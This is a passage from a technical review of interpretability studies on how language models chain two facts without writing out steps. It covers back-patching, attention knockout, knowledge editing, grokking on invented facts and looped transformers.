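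Nothing in the Dallas prompt suggests Sacramento, and a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to produce it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Haiku uses the state to find the capital. The swap required a stronger intervention when the substitute was not a US state, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

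The swap is not evidence that Haiku must represent Texas to answer Austin. Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning, which gets from Dallas to Austin without Texas, and the swap doesn't show how well the shortcut would work alone. Suppression in these experiments sets features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which may suppress Austin as well as remove Texas. A better test of necessity would set the Texas features to zero on many such questions and count how often the model still gives the right capital. The swap also replaces one fully formed representation with another, so it can't distinguish discrete stages from a cascade in which a partly identified Texas already favours Austin.

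The example is also a selected one. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs.

### Suppressing the bridge entity at the last token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested many questions on the older GPT-J. At the last token of two-hop prompts, the logit lens shows the bridge entity most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. The researchers altered the state at that token so that the bridge entity's tokens received the lowest score in the vocabulary. This clearly reduced the final probability of the answer when they did it in layers 17 to 19. Suppressing an unrelated token had no significant effect in any layer.

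The model may represent Spain and Madrid with similar vectors. If so, suppressing Spain would also suppress Madrid directly, without any lookup. Using an unrelated token as a control does not rule this out, but Zhang and colleagues also describe a correction that keeps the answer's logit-lens probability unchanged at the altered layer. If the answer's final probability still falls, the drop must arise in later layers.

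Their evidence about where the second lookup happens is weaker. They suppressed the bridge entity in individual MLP sublayers, found an effect in layers 17 to 21, and concluded that these sublayers retrieve the second fact. But as their equations define it, the test alters an MLP's output and measures the effect on that same output, so the model computes nothing in between. An appendix caption refers to the MLP's input instead, and altering the input would make this a real test of retrieval.

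### Correct answers without the words of the first hop

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deleted the first relation from two-hop prompts but kept the subject and the second relation. Two small models, GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA, could still give the right answer. The deletion removed the wording of the first hop, not the fact. *Layer-Order Inversion*, however, credits the paper with showing that a model can still answer after losing the first fact, which would be a counterexample to compulsory stages, and treats the finding as a challenge to strictly sequential accounts.

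One of their questions asks for the official currency of the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler. Deleting the first hop in this way would leave a prompt about the official currency of Thierry Mugler. People don't have official currencies, so the most natural reading supplies his country. The model still stores the fact that he was French and may well use it. Yao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single case, don't say how often it occurs, and report that it is much weaker in an aligned model. To produce a convincing counterexample, researchers would have to erase the fact from the weights, confirm that the model can no longer recall it, and then ask the two-hop question.

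Yao and colleagues also looked for the circuit behind each answer, meaning the attention heads, MLPs and connections that matter most to it. On average, 83% of the components in the first hop's circuit were also in the circuit for the two-hop question, as were 70% of those in the second hop's circuit. But the two-hop circuit also contained 71% of the components for "integrated" relations, which merge both hops into one, as "mother tongue" merges "hometown" and "language". These overlaps fit a single merged lookup as well as they fit two lookups in sequence.

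### When information leaves the song title

Biran and colleagues used attention knockout to find which layers carry the necessary information from t1 to the last position, t2. Attention gives every earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights. Setting the score for t1 to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so t2 receives nothing directly from t1 in that layer. They blocked seven neighbouring layers at a time because such transfers tend to span several layers. If the model then stopped giving the right answer, they counted those layers as critical.

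Some loss is inevitable. The words before "Imagine" can't attend to it, and "is" comes directly after it, so if the title is a single token, the song can reach the answer only through t1. Blocking every layer would therefore remove the song from the question. The informative result is which layers matter, but even then a knockout cuts off everything at t1, including both the song and the singer.

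The published figures combine knockout with two methods for decoding the bridge entity at t2. Each figure is the mean first layer at which any of the three methods detects information moving from t1 to t2.

| Model | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 12.83 | 8.10 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 15.45 | 16.99 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 10.15 | 7.45 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 29.14 | 20.06 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.94 | 8.06 |
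| Pythia 12B | 11.23 | 9.28 |

In every model except LLaMA 2 13B, information moves earlier in failures than in correct answers. In failures of LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, it moves before the average layer at which Patchscopes can read the bridge entity at t1. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, the transfer begins around layer 7 and the bridge entity appears around layer 12. This suggests that the last position may collect information from the song title before the title's position has identified the singer, which would be a different fault from a first hop that finishes late.

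Biran and colleagues applied different criteria to correctly and incorrectly answered questions. When the model had answered correctly, a knockout counted only if it made the answer wrong. When the model had already answered wrongly, any change in the generated text counted. The looser criterion will tend to register an effect in lower layers even if the information moves at the same time in both groups. Counting any change of text in both groups would remove this bias, but Biran and colleagues don't report that comparison.

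### Back-patching

Their main experiment gives the model a second chance at the question. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the two-hop prompt and save the hidden state at one position in a source layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, and overwrite the state at the same position in a lower target layer with the saved one.
3. Let the run continue from there, and read the answer.

Suppose the source is layer 20 and the target is layer 5 of a 32-layer model. The saved state has already passed through 20 layers and then passes through 27 more, so layers 6 to 20 process it twice. The experimenter doesn't need to add parameters, train the model or know the bridge entity.

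Biran and colleagues back-patched questions on which the model knew both facts but failed to combine them. They tried every pair of layers, once at t1 and once at t2, and counted a question as repaired if at least one pair produced the right answer. The table gives the number of pairs, which is L(L − 1)/2 for a model with L layers because the target layer must be lower than the source.

| Model | Failures tested | Layer pairs | Repaired at t1 | Repaired at t2 |
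|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 496 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 780 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 496 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 3,160 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 496 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 630 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

These rates are high for such a simple operation, but each counts a question as a success if any pair of layers works, and the right pair may differ from question to question. If each of 496 attempts had an independent one in 900 chance of producing the right answer, about 42% of questions would have at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states, but the calculation shows how rarely a single attempt might succeed. LLaMA 3 70B has more than six times as many pairs as the smallest models, which may account for part of its higher rate. Biran and colleagues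 acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

The same rule explains why the success rate was 100% everywhere on questions that the models already answered correctly. This means only that at least one patch per question left the answer intact, and a copy from one layer to the layer just below may change very little.

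Neither the paper nor its appendices report a control that makes the same number of attempts with random vectors of similar size, or with states from unrelated questions. This baseline matters because the model has learned both facts in these failures, and the right answer may already rank second or third among its possible outputs. Almost any disturbance that weakens the top-ranked answer could then make the model answer correctly.

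The pattern of successes is some evidence that the patches do more than disturb the model at random. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at t1 work best with states from the lower layers, where the first hop takes place, while patches at t2 work best with states from the upper layers. Random disturbance would not obviously explain this difference. Patches also work better at low target layers, but this is weaker evidence, because a disturbance there has more layers in which to affect the answer.

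### Why a second pass might help

Biran and colleagues favour the explanation that copying the hidden state for Lennon back to a lower layer gives the model access to a fact that the upper layers can't look up. But they also mention that a model may run out of layers, in which case the extra depth alone would help by giving the second hop room to finish. Another possibility is that the model has already performed both hops but ranks the right answer just below a wrong one, and the patch strengthens the right answer or weakens the wrong one.

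Experiments could separate these explanations. If extra depth explains the effect, success should rise with the number of layers that run twice. If the location of the facts explains it, success should drop once the target lies above the layers that store the second fact, however many layers run again. If the patch only tips the choice between nearly tied answers, it should work mainly on questions where the right answer was already present. The existing heat maps can't separate depth from location, because moving the target down both repeats more layers and restores access to lower ones.

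Comparing the two positions doesn't settle the matter either. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching t2 corrects more answers than back-patching t1, and Biran and colleagues suggest that the last position may be the main point of failure. A plausible reason is that patching t1 can make Lennon available sooner, but the model must still move that information to t2 and retrieve his wife there. Patching t2 can put both Lennon and the spouse relation into the lower layers together.

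However, the advantage is substantial only in LLaMA 3 8B, at 31 questions out of 371. It is 3 out of 595 in LLaMA 3 70B and 5 out of 351 in LLaMA 2 7B, and in both Pythia models t1 does better. Success at t2 also doesn't require a new second hop. Patchscopes could already read the right answer at t2 in 40% of LLaMA 3 8B's failures, so a second pass may just have amplified it. Biran and colleagues don't report whether the repaired questions are mostly the ones where the answer was already readable.

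### When the bridge entity beats the answer

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) provide evidence of such a contest. Their prompts put the relations after the source entity, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". Here the bridge entity is Mozart's mother, Maria, and the answer is Leopold. They first studied how LLaMA 2 7B answers single-hop questions, scoring each neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the model's prediction.

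"Two-Hop Questions and Layer Order in Transformers" found two kinds of knowledge in different layers. Layers 7 to 20 turn "Mozart" into a set of features that includes both his parents. Layers 20 to 31 combine these features with the relation to select one parent. At the word "Mozart's", the question hasn't yet specified his mother or father, and the model's scores for Maria and Leopold differ little in any layer. At later positions, the gap starts to widen sharply around layer 19 or 20.

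For the second hop, the model would have to do the same with Maria, first building up her features and then selecting her husband. If the model identifies her only after layer 20, the layers that supply those features have already run.

This is much later than layer 9, where Patchscopes first detects the bridge entity in the same model on Biran and colleagues' questions. Both the method and the word order differ. In "the performer of Imagine", the relation comes before the song title, so the model can use it at the title's position from the lowest layers, but in "Mozart's mother" it comes after the name and isn't available at the name's position in any layer. Any range of layers given for the first hop may therefore apply to only one way of phrasing the question.

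To study errors, Yu and colleagues compared the model's scores for three candidate answers on 568 two-hop questions in which all three entities are people. The right answer (Leopold) scored highest on 52.3% of the questions. The bridge entity (Maria) scored highest on 42.4%, which is almost nine in ten of the errors. On the other 5.3%, the highest score went to the person reached by skipping the first relation (Mozart's wife, Constanze).

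The proposed mechanism depends on the model processing each word without seeing later ones. The state at "mother" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or with another relation. If it continued with "is", the next word would be "Maria", and the upper layers at "mother" already promote her name. In failures, the last position picks up this information around layer 28. On this account, the second hop does begin in the remaining layers, which use the information to raise the probability of Leopold a little, but the information itself raises the probability of Maria more.

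Activation patching results partly support this. In LLaMA 2 7B, the position of the first relation accounts for 5.4% of the total effect in failures and 1.7% in correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares are 18.0% and 5.0%. But the failures here are by definition questions on which the model chose the bridge entity, so the position that carries the bridge entity is bound to matter more. The figures show where the wrong answer came from, but not that the model would have been right if Maria had appeared earlier.

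Yao and colleagues saw something similar after editing a model's weights to change Mugler's home country from France to China. When they asked for that country's currency and its capital, the edited model answered "China" both times. An attention head that had retrieved the second-hop answer before the edit now retrieved the new bridge entity. An edit can make a fact unnaturally dominant, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in an unedited model.

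### A trained route back to the lower layers

Yu and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a new component, also called back attention. The model first completes a normal pass. An additional attention sublayer then lets a low layer read states from higher layers, and the model runs again with the result added to the low layer's input. Leaving out the division into heads, the added vectors are

B = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V W, with Q = h_low W_Q, K = h_high W_K and V = h_high W_V

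where h_low contains the states in the low layer, h_high those in the higher layers, d is the dimension of the queries and keys, and the W matrices are learned. Back-patching copies one state to a lower layer at the same position. Back attention learns which states to bring down and can move them between positions. On the Mozart question, it learned to bring information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last position.

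With back attention in layer 6, accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, and by 30 to 34 percentage points in three other models. However, Yu and colleagues trained the new component on the task and compared the result with the original models, which had no such training, so some of the gain may come from learning the format of the questions or which answers are common. Training a component of the same size that reads only from its own layer would show how much of the gain comes from reading later layers.

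Their experiment with very small transformers is a fairer comparison, because they trained all the models from scratch on the same sums of two or three numbers. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer one 92.5%, and a one-layer one with back attention 93.8%. A second run through one layer can therefore replace a second layer on this task. But a one-layer model stores all the sums it memorises in that layer, so a second run adds depth and renews access to those sums at the same time.

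In the older Llama 7B, Yu and colleagues trained back attention on sums of three numbers, with a separate version for each layer. Accuracy peaked at 93.2% when back attention fed into layer 6 and declined steadily as they moved it higher. Every version received training, so training can't explain the decline. As with back-patching, though, a higher entry point leaves the model fewer layers to repeat and less of its stored knowledge to use.

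### Edits that the second hop misses

Knowledge editing is a more direct way to test where the fact used in the second hop comes from. Editing methods change selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. Zhang and colleagues used one called PMET on layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, for example to change the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. They then asked two-hop questions in which the edited fact was either the first hop, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", or the second, as in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

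After an edit to the first-hop fact, the model gave the new answer on 64.3% of questions. After an edit to the second-hop fact, it did so on only 2.9%, although the unedited model had given the original answer to 41.7% of those questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the second hop draws on deeper MLP layers, which the edit left unchanged. One would expect this if the bridge entity, Spain, emerges above layer 8 when the prompt doesn't name it.

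A shortcut from Barcelona to Madrid would also remain after the edit, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe removing such questions. A successful edit in certain layers also doesn't prove that the model originally stored the fact there. Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the original storage intact and add a signal on top of it.

Zhang and colleagues made a second edit in layers 16 to 20, using two-hop prompts that end in the edited fact. On a larger set of questions in which the edits fall mainly in the later hops, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. This supports the idea that the deeper layers matter, but the two-hop prompts used the same types of relation as the test questions, so the edit may partly have taught the model to give the new answer to questions of that form.

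Their comparisons suggest that depth alone doesn't explain the original failure. On a subset of the questions, the ordinary edit in the lower layers reached 15.9%. Repeating the single-hop edit in the deeper layers raised this only to 17.7%, and using two-hop prompts in the lower layers gave 15.1%. Combining two-hop prompts with deeper layers gave 28.4%. An edit makes an MLP respond to a particular input, and the vector for Spain may be different when a model infers Spain from Barcelona than when it reads "Spain" in the prompt. Back-patching has the same difficulty, since copying the vector for Lennon from layer 20 to layer 5 makes a fact in the lower layers available only if those layers can use the vector in its layer-20 form.

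## Training on invented facts: when models learn to chain two facts

Invented facts rule out memorised answers more reliably than any filter on questions about real people. If experimenters make up the entities and link them at random, no text connects the start of a chain with its end, so the model can't have seen the answer before the experiment.

With invented facts, experimenters can also control how each fact appears in training. They can show some facts both alone and inside two-hop examples, and others only alone. If a model can chain facts from the first group but not the second, the failure is due neither to missing knowledge of the facts nor to a general inability to chain. The drawback is that the setups are artificial, since many of these studies train small networks on questions only three tokens long.

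### Delayed generalisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, devised a set-up that several later studies copy. They drew a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 outgoing relations, and each of these leads to another random entity, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. The two-hop facts follow from one rule:

(e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3) ⟹ (e1, r1, r2, e3)

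The model reads e1, r1 and r2 as three tokens and has to predict e3.

Wang and colleagues included every atomic fact in the training data but left a random 5% of them out of the two-hop examples. They could then test the model on two kinds of new question. The first combines facts that the model saw in other two-hop examples, but never as a pair. The second tests out-of-distribution composition, which means chaining atomic facts that never appeared in any two-hop training example.

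The model was an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained from scratch. After about 14,000 steps, it answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new pairs had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy then kept rising and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On out-of-distribution composition, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

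The length of the delay depends on the ratio of two-hop examples to atomic facts. The ratio was 7.2 in the run just described. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new pairs before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay isn't essential. Enlarging the graph at the same ratio had no such effect, and larger models only needed fewer steps. The ratio may be much lower in natural data. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of multi-hop questions about real entities.

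Wang and colleagues explain the switch from memory to chaining by counting what each method has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorises everything must store 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 313,600 items in total. A model that chains needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the solution that stores less. In line with this explanation, the model generalised sooner with stronger weight decay.

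### A circuit in two halves

To find out how the trained model chains facts, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and activation patching to 300 training questions. For the patching, they took replacement states from runs with one different input token and counted how often the top-ranked answer changed.

Removing the weak connections left a simple circuit. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and leave the bridge entity at the position of r1. At the position of r2, the layer 5 state still represents the relation. The layers above combine the bridge entity with this relation and retrieve the second fact. Since the lower layers have already run by then, the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact.

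The logit lens can decode a bridge entity that the model barely uses. It found the bridge entity at layer 5 throughout the delayed phase, starting when the model had only just fitted its training data. At that point, replacing the state had very little effect on the answer, so the model was still answering mostly from memory. The effect grew as the model learned to answer new questions.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) overlooks this possibility when it justifies its search for the bridge entity by claiming that "any correct solution, at least implicitly, passes through this latent bridge". The network trained by Wang and colleagues answered thousands of questions correctly before it relied on the bridge. The claim is more likely to hold for questions the model has never seen.

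*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses a graph of the same size and an 8-layer model, and adds a stricter test of what the layer 5 state contains. The experimenters took a bridge entity's state from an unrelated atomic fact and inserted it into a two-hop question. For the Imagine question, this would mean taking a "Lennon" vector from a prompt about who wrote the book *In His Own Write*. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so that the original answer could not already be there.

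Late in training, the model still gave the answer to the original question when the song had in effect changed but the performer had not. This complements the experiment that swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the experimenters put random noise in the same place, accuracy dropped. This is some of the best evidence that a model needs the first hop, although noise can disturb the upper layers in ways other than removing the bridge entity.

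The same model also provides evidence about when the second hop starts. When the experimenters blocked attention from r2 to r1 in three neighbouring layers at a time, accuracy barely changed in the lower layers but fell to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. The second hop therefore doesn't need partial results from the first. Wang and colleagues likewise found that changing e1 or r1 did not affect the layer 5 state at r2. However, they judged this by the state's top-ranked token, which could stay the same even if the state had already shifted slightly towards some answers. A weak cascade remains possible, but the model behaves much more like one with discrete stages.

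### Three and four hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer chains. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on short English sentences about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations. The training data included every atomic fact and a random sample of the questions, and the test used questions outside the sample.

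For two hops, 20,000 training questions were enough. Longer chains needed many more, as the test accuracies below show. A dash means the dataset doesn't contain that many different questions.

| Hops | 20,000 training questions | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | – | – |
| 3 | 2.5% | 94.6% | – |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 100% |

Yao, Du and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. They base this on three chain lengths and a coarse set of data budgets, and they didn't look for the smallest budget that works for two hops. The number of possible questions grows even faster, from 40,000 to 800,000 to 16 million, so the successful budgets cover 50%, 25% and 12.5% of them.

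The number of combinations seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of steps. When the first two relations in every four-hop question were always the same, the model learned four-hop questions from only 20,000 examples. Training on shorter chains first also helped. The model then needed 100,000 questions to learn four hops, down from 2 million.

To see how the successful four-hop model works, the researchers trained linear classifiers to identify each entity in the chain from the hidden states. The classifiers could identify all the entities at the last token of the prompt, but few elsewhere. The researchers then patched the last token with states from other questions that differed in only one entity in the chain. Changing the first entity had its largest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities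 mattered in still higher layers. Yao, Du and colleagues call this layer-wise lookup. The circuits for the first three entities appeared together, after about 17,000 training steps.

Models with fewer layers did worse. On the smaller dataset, two-hop accuracy was 31% with two layers and 96% with three, while four-hop accuracy rose from 38% with three layers to 83% with four and 95% with five. The researchers also prove, under a restriction on attention, that the number of layers needed grows with the length of the chain.

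This is strong evidence that a model can resolve hops in fixed bands of layers, but the dataset favors this solution. The 500 people form five groups, every question starts in the lowest group, and every relation leads to the next group up. A fact about someone in the second group is therefore always the second hop of a question. Unlike the model trained on the random graph, this one has little need to store a copy of each fact for every hop. Natural facts are not sorted by hop in this way.

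The tests also use only familiar facts. There are 20,000 two-hop training questions and 2,000 facts that can serve as a second hop, so each of these facts appears in about ten questions on average. The perfect scores therefore don't measure out-of-distribution composition.

### A task without a second lookup

Wang and colleagues ran a control to test whether the set-aside facts were unusable in any combination. They trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example by age. Each of the 1,000 entities had 20 attributes, and each attribute had 20 possible values. Given an attribute and two entities, the model had to predict whether the first entity's value was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second's. They again withheld some of the atomic facts, this time 10%, from the comparisons in training.

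Here the model learned to handle the withheld facts as well, again long after it had fitted its training data. Patching and decoding show that it could do so because the layers up to layer 5 look up both values in parallel, each at its own entity's position, and the layers above compare them. The model never has to look up a fact again in the higher layers, so one copy in the lower layers is enough.

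The comparison task still has a serial dependency, because the model must know both ages before it can compare them, but it has no second lookup that starts from the result of the first. The control therefore shows that a model can learn a fact in isolation and later use it in the first of two successive steps. This suggests that composition fails because of the second lookup, rather than because it requires successive steps.

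However, the tasks also differ in what the second step requires. Comparison has only three possible outcomes for each attribute, and the upper layers can learn to compare any two values from examples with familiar entities. In composition, the second step depends on thousands of arbitrary facts, and training on some of them gives no information about the others. A closer control would keep the composition task and change which of the two hops is unfamiliar.

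### Only the second fact has to be familiar

Wang and colleagues drew both facts in their out-of-distribution test from the set-aside group, so their results couldn't show which hop was at fault. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a newer study, also tests mixed pairs, with one familiar fact and one unfamiliar fact. In the table, "familiar" means that the fact appears inside two-hop training examples, and "unfamiliar" means that the model has learned it only in isolation.

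| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | about 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | over 80%, but later in training |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | almost zero |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | almost zero |

After 3.5 million training steps, the model can use an unfamiliar fact as the first hop, though this takes longer to learn. It still can't use one as the second hop, even if the first hop is routine.

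The way the model answers single-hop questions suggests a reason. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in the lower layers sharply reduced single-hop accuracy, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy only slightly, so the lookup is over by then. A simple linear function also predicts the final state from the layer 5 state almost perfectly for single-hop questions, but much less well for two-hop questions. An atomic fact on its own therefore teaches the upper layers only to turn an answer that is already there into an output and gives them no practice in looking anything up.

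### Invented facts in large models

These findings may not apply to large language models. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned existing models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts written in ordinary English. The facts came in 693 chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 paraphrases for each question. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"). For the other 243, which were used for testing, it included only the separate facts.

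The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions if they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct town hardly more probability than a random town from the test set. Both hops in these questions were unfamiliar in the sense used by the smaller studies, and the large models failed in the same way as the small ones.

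They did better in three other settings.

In the first, each pair of related facts always appeared in the same training document, and Llama answered some of the test questions correctly. But Balesni and colleagues point out that the documents mention Russ before Showing, so training makes "Russ" a direct predictor of "Showing". Because the model could use this shortcut, its correct answers are not evidence that it goes through Hay.

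In the second, the facts were in the prompt, among those of ten other chains, and Llama had no special training. It again answered some questions correctly. Attention can read both facts from the prompt here, so the model doesn't need to retrieve either from its weights. Not every model of that size can do this. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a prompt of seven short sentences. The prompt contained three people's birth years, statements matching three other people to them by birth year, and a question about when one of those other people was born.

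The third setting combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps, though it knew only about 65% of the real facts to begin with. No training text links Nadia to Scala's creator, so this is good evidence of latent reasoning, even though the model failed on most questions.

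Balesni and colleagues find this success surprising and don't explain it, but the results of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggest an explanation. In all 17 sets, the invented fact came first and the real one second. A large model was probably trained on many sentences that imply a language such as Scala without naming it, which would have given it practice using facts about Scala as a second hop. If so, these questions resemble the ones the small model could answer, with an unfamiliar first fact and a familiar second one.

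If this explanation is right, models should usually fail to chain a real fact followed by an invented one. Balesni and colleagues don't report that test, although they state their conclusion for either order. The closest evidence comes from the edits to GPT-J. The edited model used changed first-hop facts far more often than changed second-hop facts.

The difficulty also appears with large sets of facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses 100,000 invented people and tests models on questions such as when a person's friend has a birthday. In most of its settings, models rarely gave the right date for a held-out group of people, even when they could correctly name the friend and give that friend's birthday in answer to separate questions.

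### Three explanations of the failure

The failures have at least three possible explanations. The first hop may end too late, leaving too few layers for the second. The second fact may be missing from the later layers because the model stores it only in particular layers and cannot look it up from others, which is called depth-local storage. Or the bridge entity may have the wrong form. A model learns "Russ is married to Hay" by producing Hay as an output, but it learns "Hay was born in Showing" by reading Hay as an input. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the vector used to output Hay may not work as the input to another lookup.

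#### Is the first hop too late?

In the small models, a late first hop can't explain the failures. When the first fact is familiar, the model answers nearly all questions with a familiar second fact and almost none with an unfamiliar one, even though both use the same kind of first hop. Wang and colleagues also checked the failed questions directly and found the bridge entity at layer 5, as in the successful ones.

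The bridge entity arrives equally late whether the model succeeds or fails. The difference is whether the upper layers can use the second fact. If the model can look up that fact only in layers 1 to 5, one can still say that the bridge entity arrives "too late" for it.

The evidence from large models is less clear. Balesni and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the end of the words that describe it. One version of the term rewarded states from which the logit lens could read the entity, and the other rewarded states that resembled the entity's input embedding, the vector that represents the word before the first layer. The second version could have tested the wrong-form explanation, since it trains the model to represent the bridge entity in the form of an input.

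Neither version improved two-hop accuracy. But Llama learned to produce the required state only for the training questions, and on test questions the state stayed close to chance on both measures. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training doesn't make the first hop generalise, but it can't show what the model would have done with a bridge entity in the right place and form.

#### Is the second fact missing from the later layers?

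Balesni and colleagues argue that the order of storage can't be the only problem. If a model stored its facts at random depths, the first fact would lie below the second in about half of all pairs, and accuracy should be around 50%. This calculation depends on facts being spread evenly over the layers. In Wang and colleagues' model, the facts learned in isolation are available only in the lower layers, so accuracy is zero.

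In a more informative experiment, they trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the first facts, then only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, and then all the layers on two-hop examples. They ran this sequence twice. This should have put the facts in the right layer order, but the model still performed at about chance level on new two-hop questions.

This counts against the idea that only location matters, but it is not decisive. Changing only the weights in layers 0 to 12 doesn't guarantee that the bridge entity is ready by layer 12, because those layers may store something that later layers have to finish decoding. The procedure also made the model worse at recalling the single facts and at answering with written steps.

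The small model allows a more direct intervention. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* collected the trained model's layer 5 vectors for each entity and relation in two-hop questions. It paired these vectors to form the unfamiliar atomic facts, fed the pairs into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the right answers, without adding any two-hop examples with unfamiliar facts. Accuracy on questions with an unfamiliar second fact improved substantially.

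So the model could chain these facts once its upper layers had learned them, which again rules out a first hop that ends too late. But the training put the facts into the upper layers and also taught those layers to recognise the bridge entity in its layer 5 form. Either change could have made the chaining possible.

#### Does the bridge entity have the wrong form?

Separating the two would require putting the facts into the upper layers in a different form. Another experiment in the same study comes close to this. After each round of ordinary training, the experimenters also trained the upper four layers on all the atomic facts, using the input embeddings of the entities and relations. Accuracy on questions with a familiar first fact and an unfamiliar second fact rose to nearly 100%.

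The procedure may have done more than put the facts in the upper layers, so this result may not show that their location alone was enough. Ordinary training continued at the same time, and the experimenters believe that the combination pulled the model's internal vectors for entities towards their input embeddings, which would have corrected the vectors' form as well. The procedure also lowered accuracy on questions with an unfamiliar first fact and a familiar second fact from over 80% to about 6%.

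An earlier phase of the ordinary training provides better evidence that form matters. For a while, the model could answer new questions made of two familiar facts but not questions with an unfamiliar first fact. The second facts were familiar in both cases, so the upper layers already contained them. During this phase, the model often failed when the experimenters took the bridge entity's vector from an unfamiliar fact and inserted it into a familiar question. Later these insertions began to work, and accuracy on questions with an unfamiliar first fact rose at the same time.

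The most likely explanation for this delay is that familiar and unfamiliar facts at first produced different vectors for the same entity, and the upper layers could use only one of them. Alternatively, the model may still have been resolving the unfamiliar facts above layer 5 at that point, in which case their first hop did end too late. A missing second fact can't explain the delay.

The vectors for one entity can differ greatly. In the fully trained small model, a bridge entity's layer 5 vector and the layer 1 vector for the same entity when it appears in the prompt are practically unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about −0.003. The upper layers can still use the layer 5 vector for the second hop when the second fact is familiar, but the model may fail to retrieve a fact from one vector if it learned the fact from the other.

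If a bridge vector is in the wrong form, back-patching it into the lower layers should not let the model retrieve the second fact there either. So if even some of the back-patching repairs in pretrained models worked by giving the second hop access to a fact in those layers, the vector's form must sometimes be usable in large models.

Storage and form may be two parts of one problem, since whether the upper layers "contain" a fact depends on which vector they receive. The edits to GPT-J fit this view, because moving them to deeper layers helped a lot only when combined with two-hop prompts, where the bridge entity has the form that the first hop produces.

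## Running the same layers more than once

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times, so a second hop can go back to facts stored in the lower layers. If H(r) stands for the vectors at all positions after r passes, and f for the whole block, then

H(r+1) = f(H(r))

H(0) is the embedded input, and the answer comes from the last pass. A block of four layers that runs twice has an effective depth of eight, but the second four steps use the same weights as the first four.

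The steps still happen in order, because the second pass needs the output of the first. But the same stored facts are available in every pass. Suppose an eight-layer transformer can't chain two invented facts, but a four-layer block that runs twice can. Both models apply eight layers in sequence, and both have to find the bridge entity before they can look it up, so neither a lack of depth nor the need for sequence can explain the failure. The remaining difference is that the looped model can retrieve the second fact with the layers that learned it.

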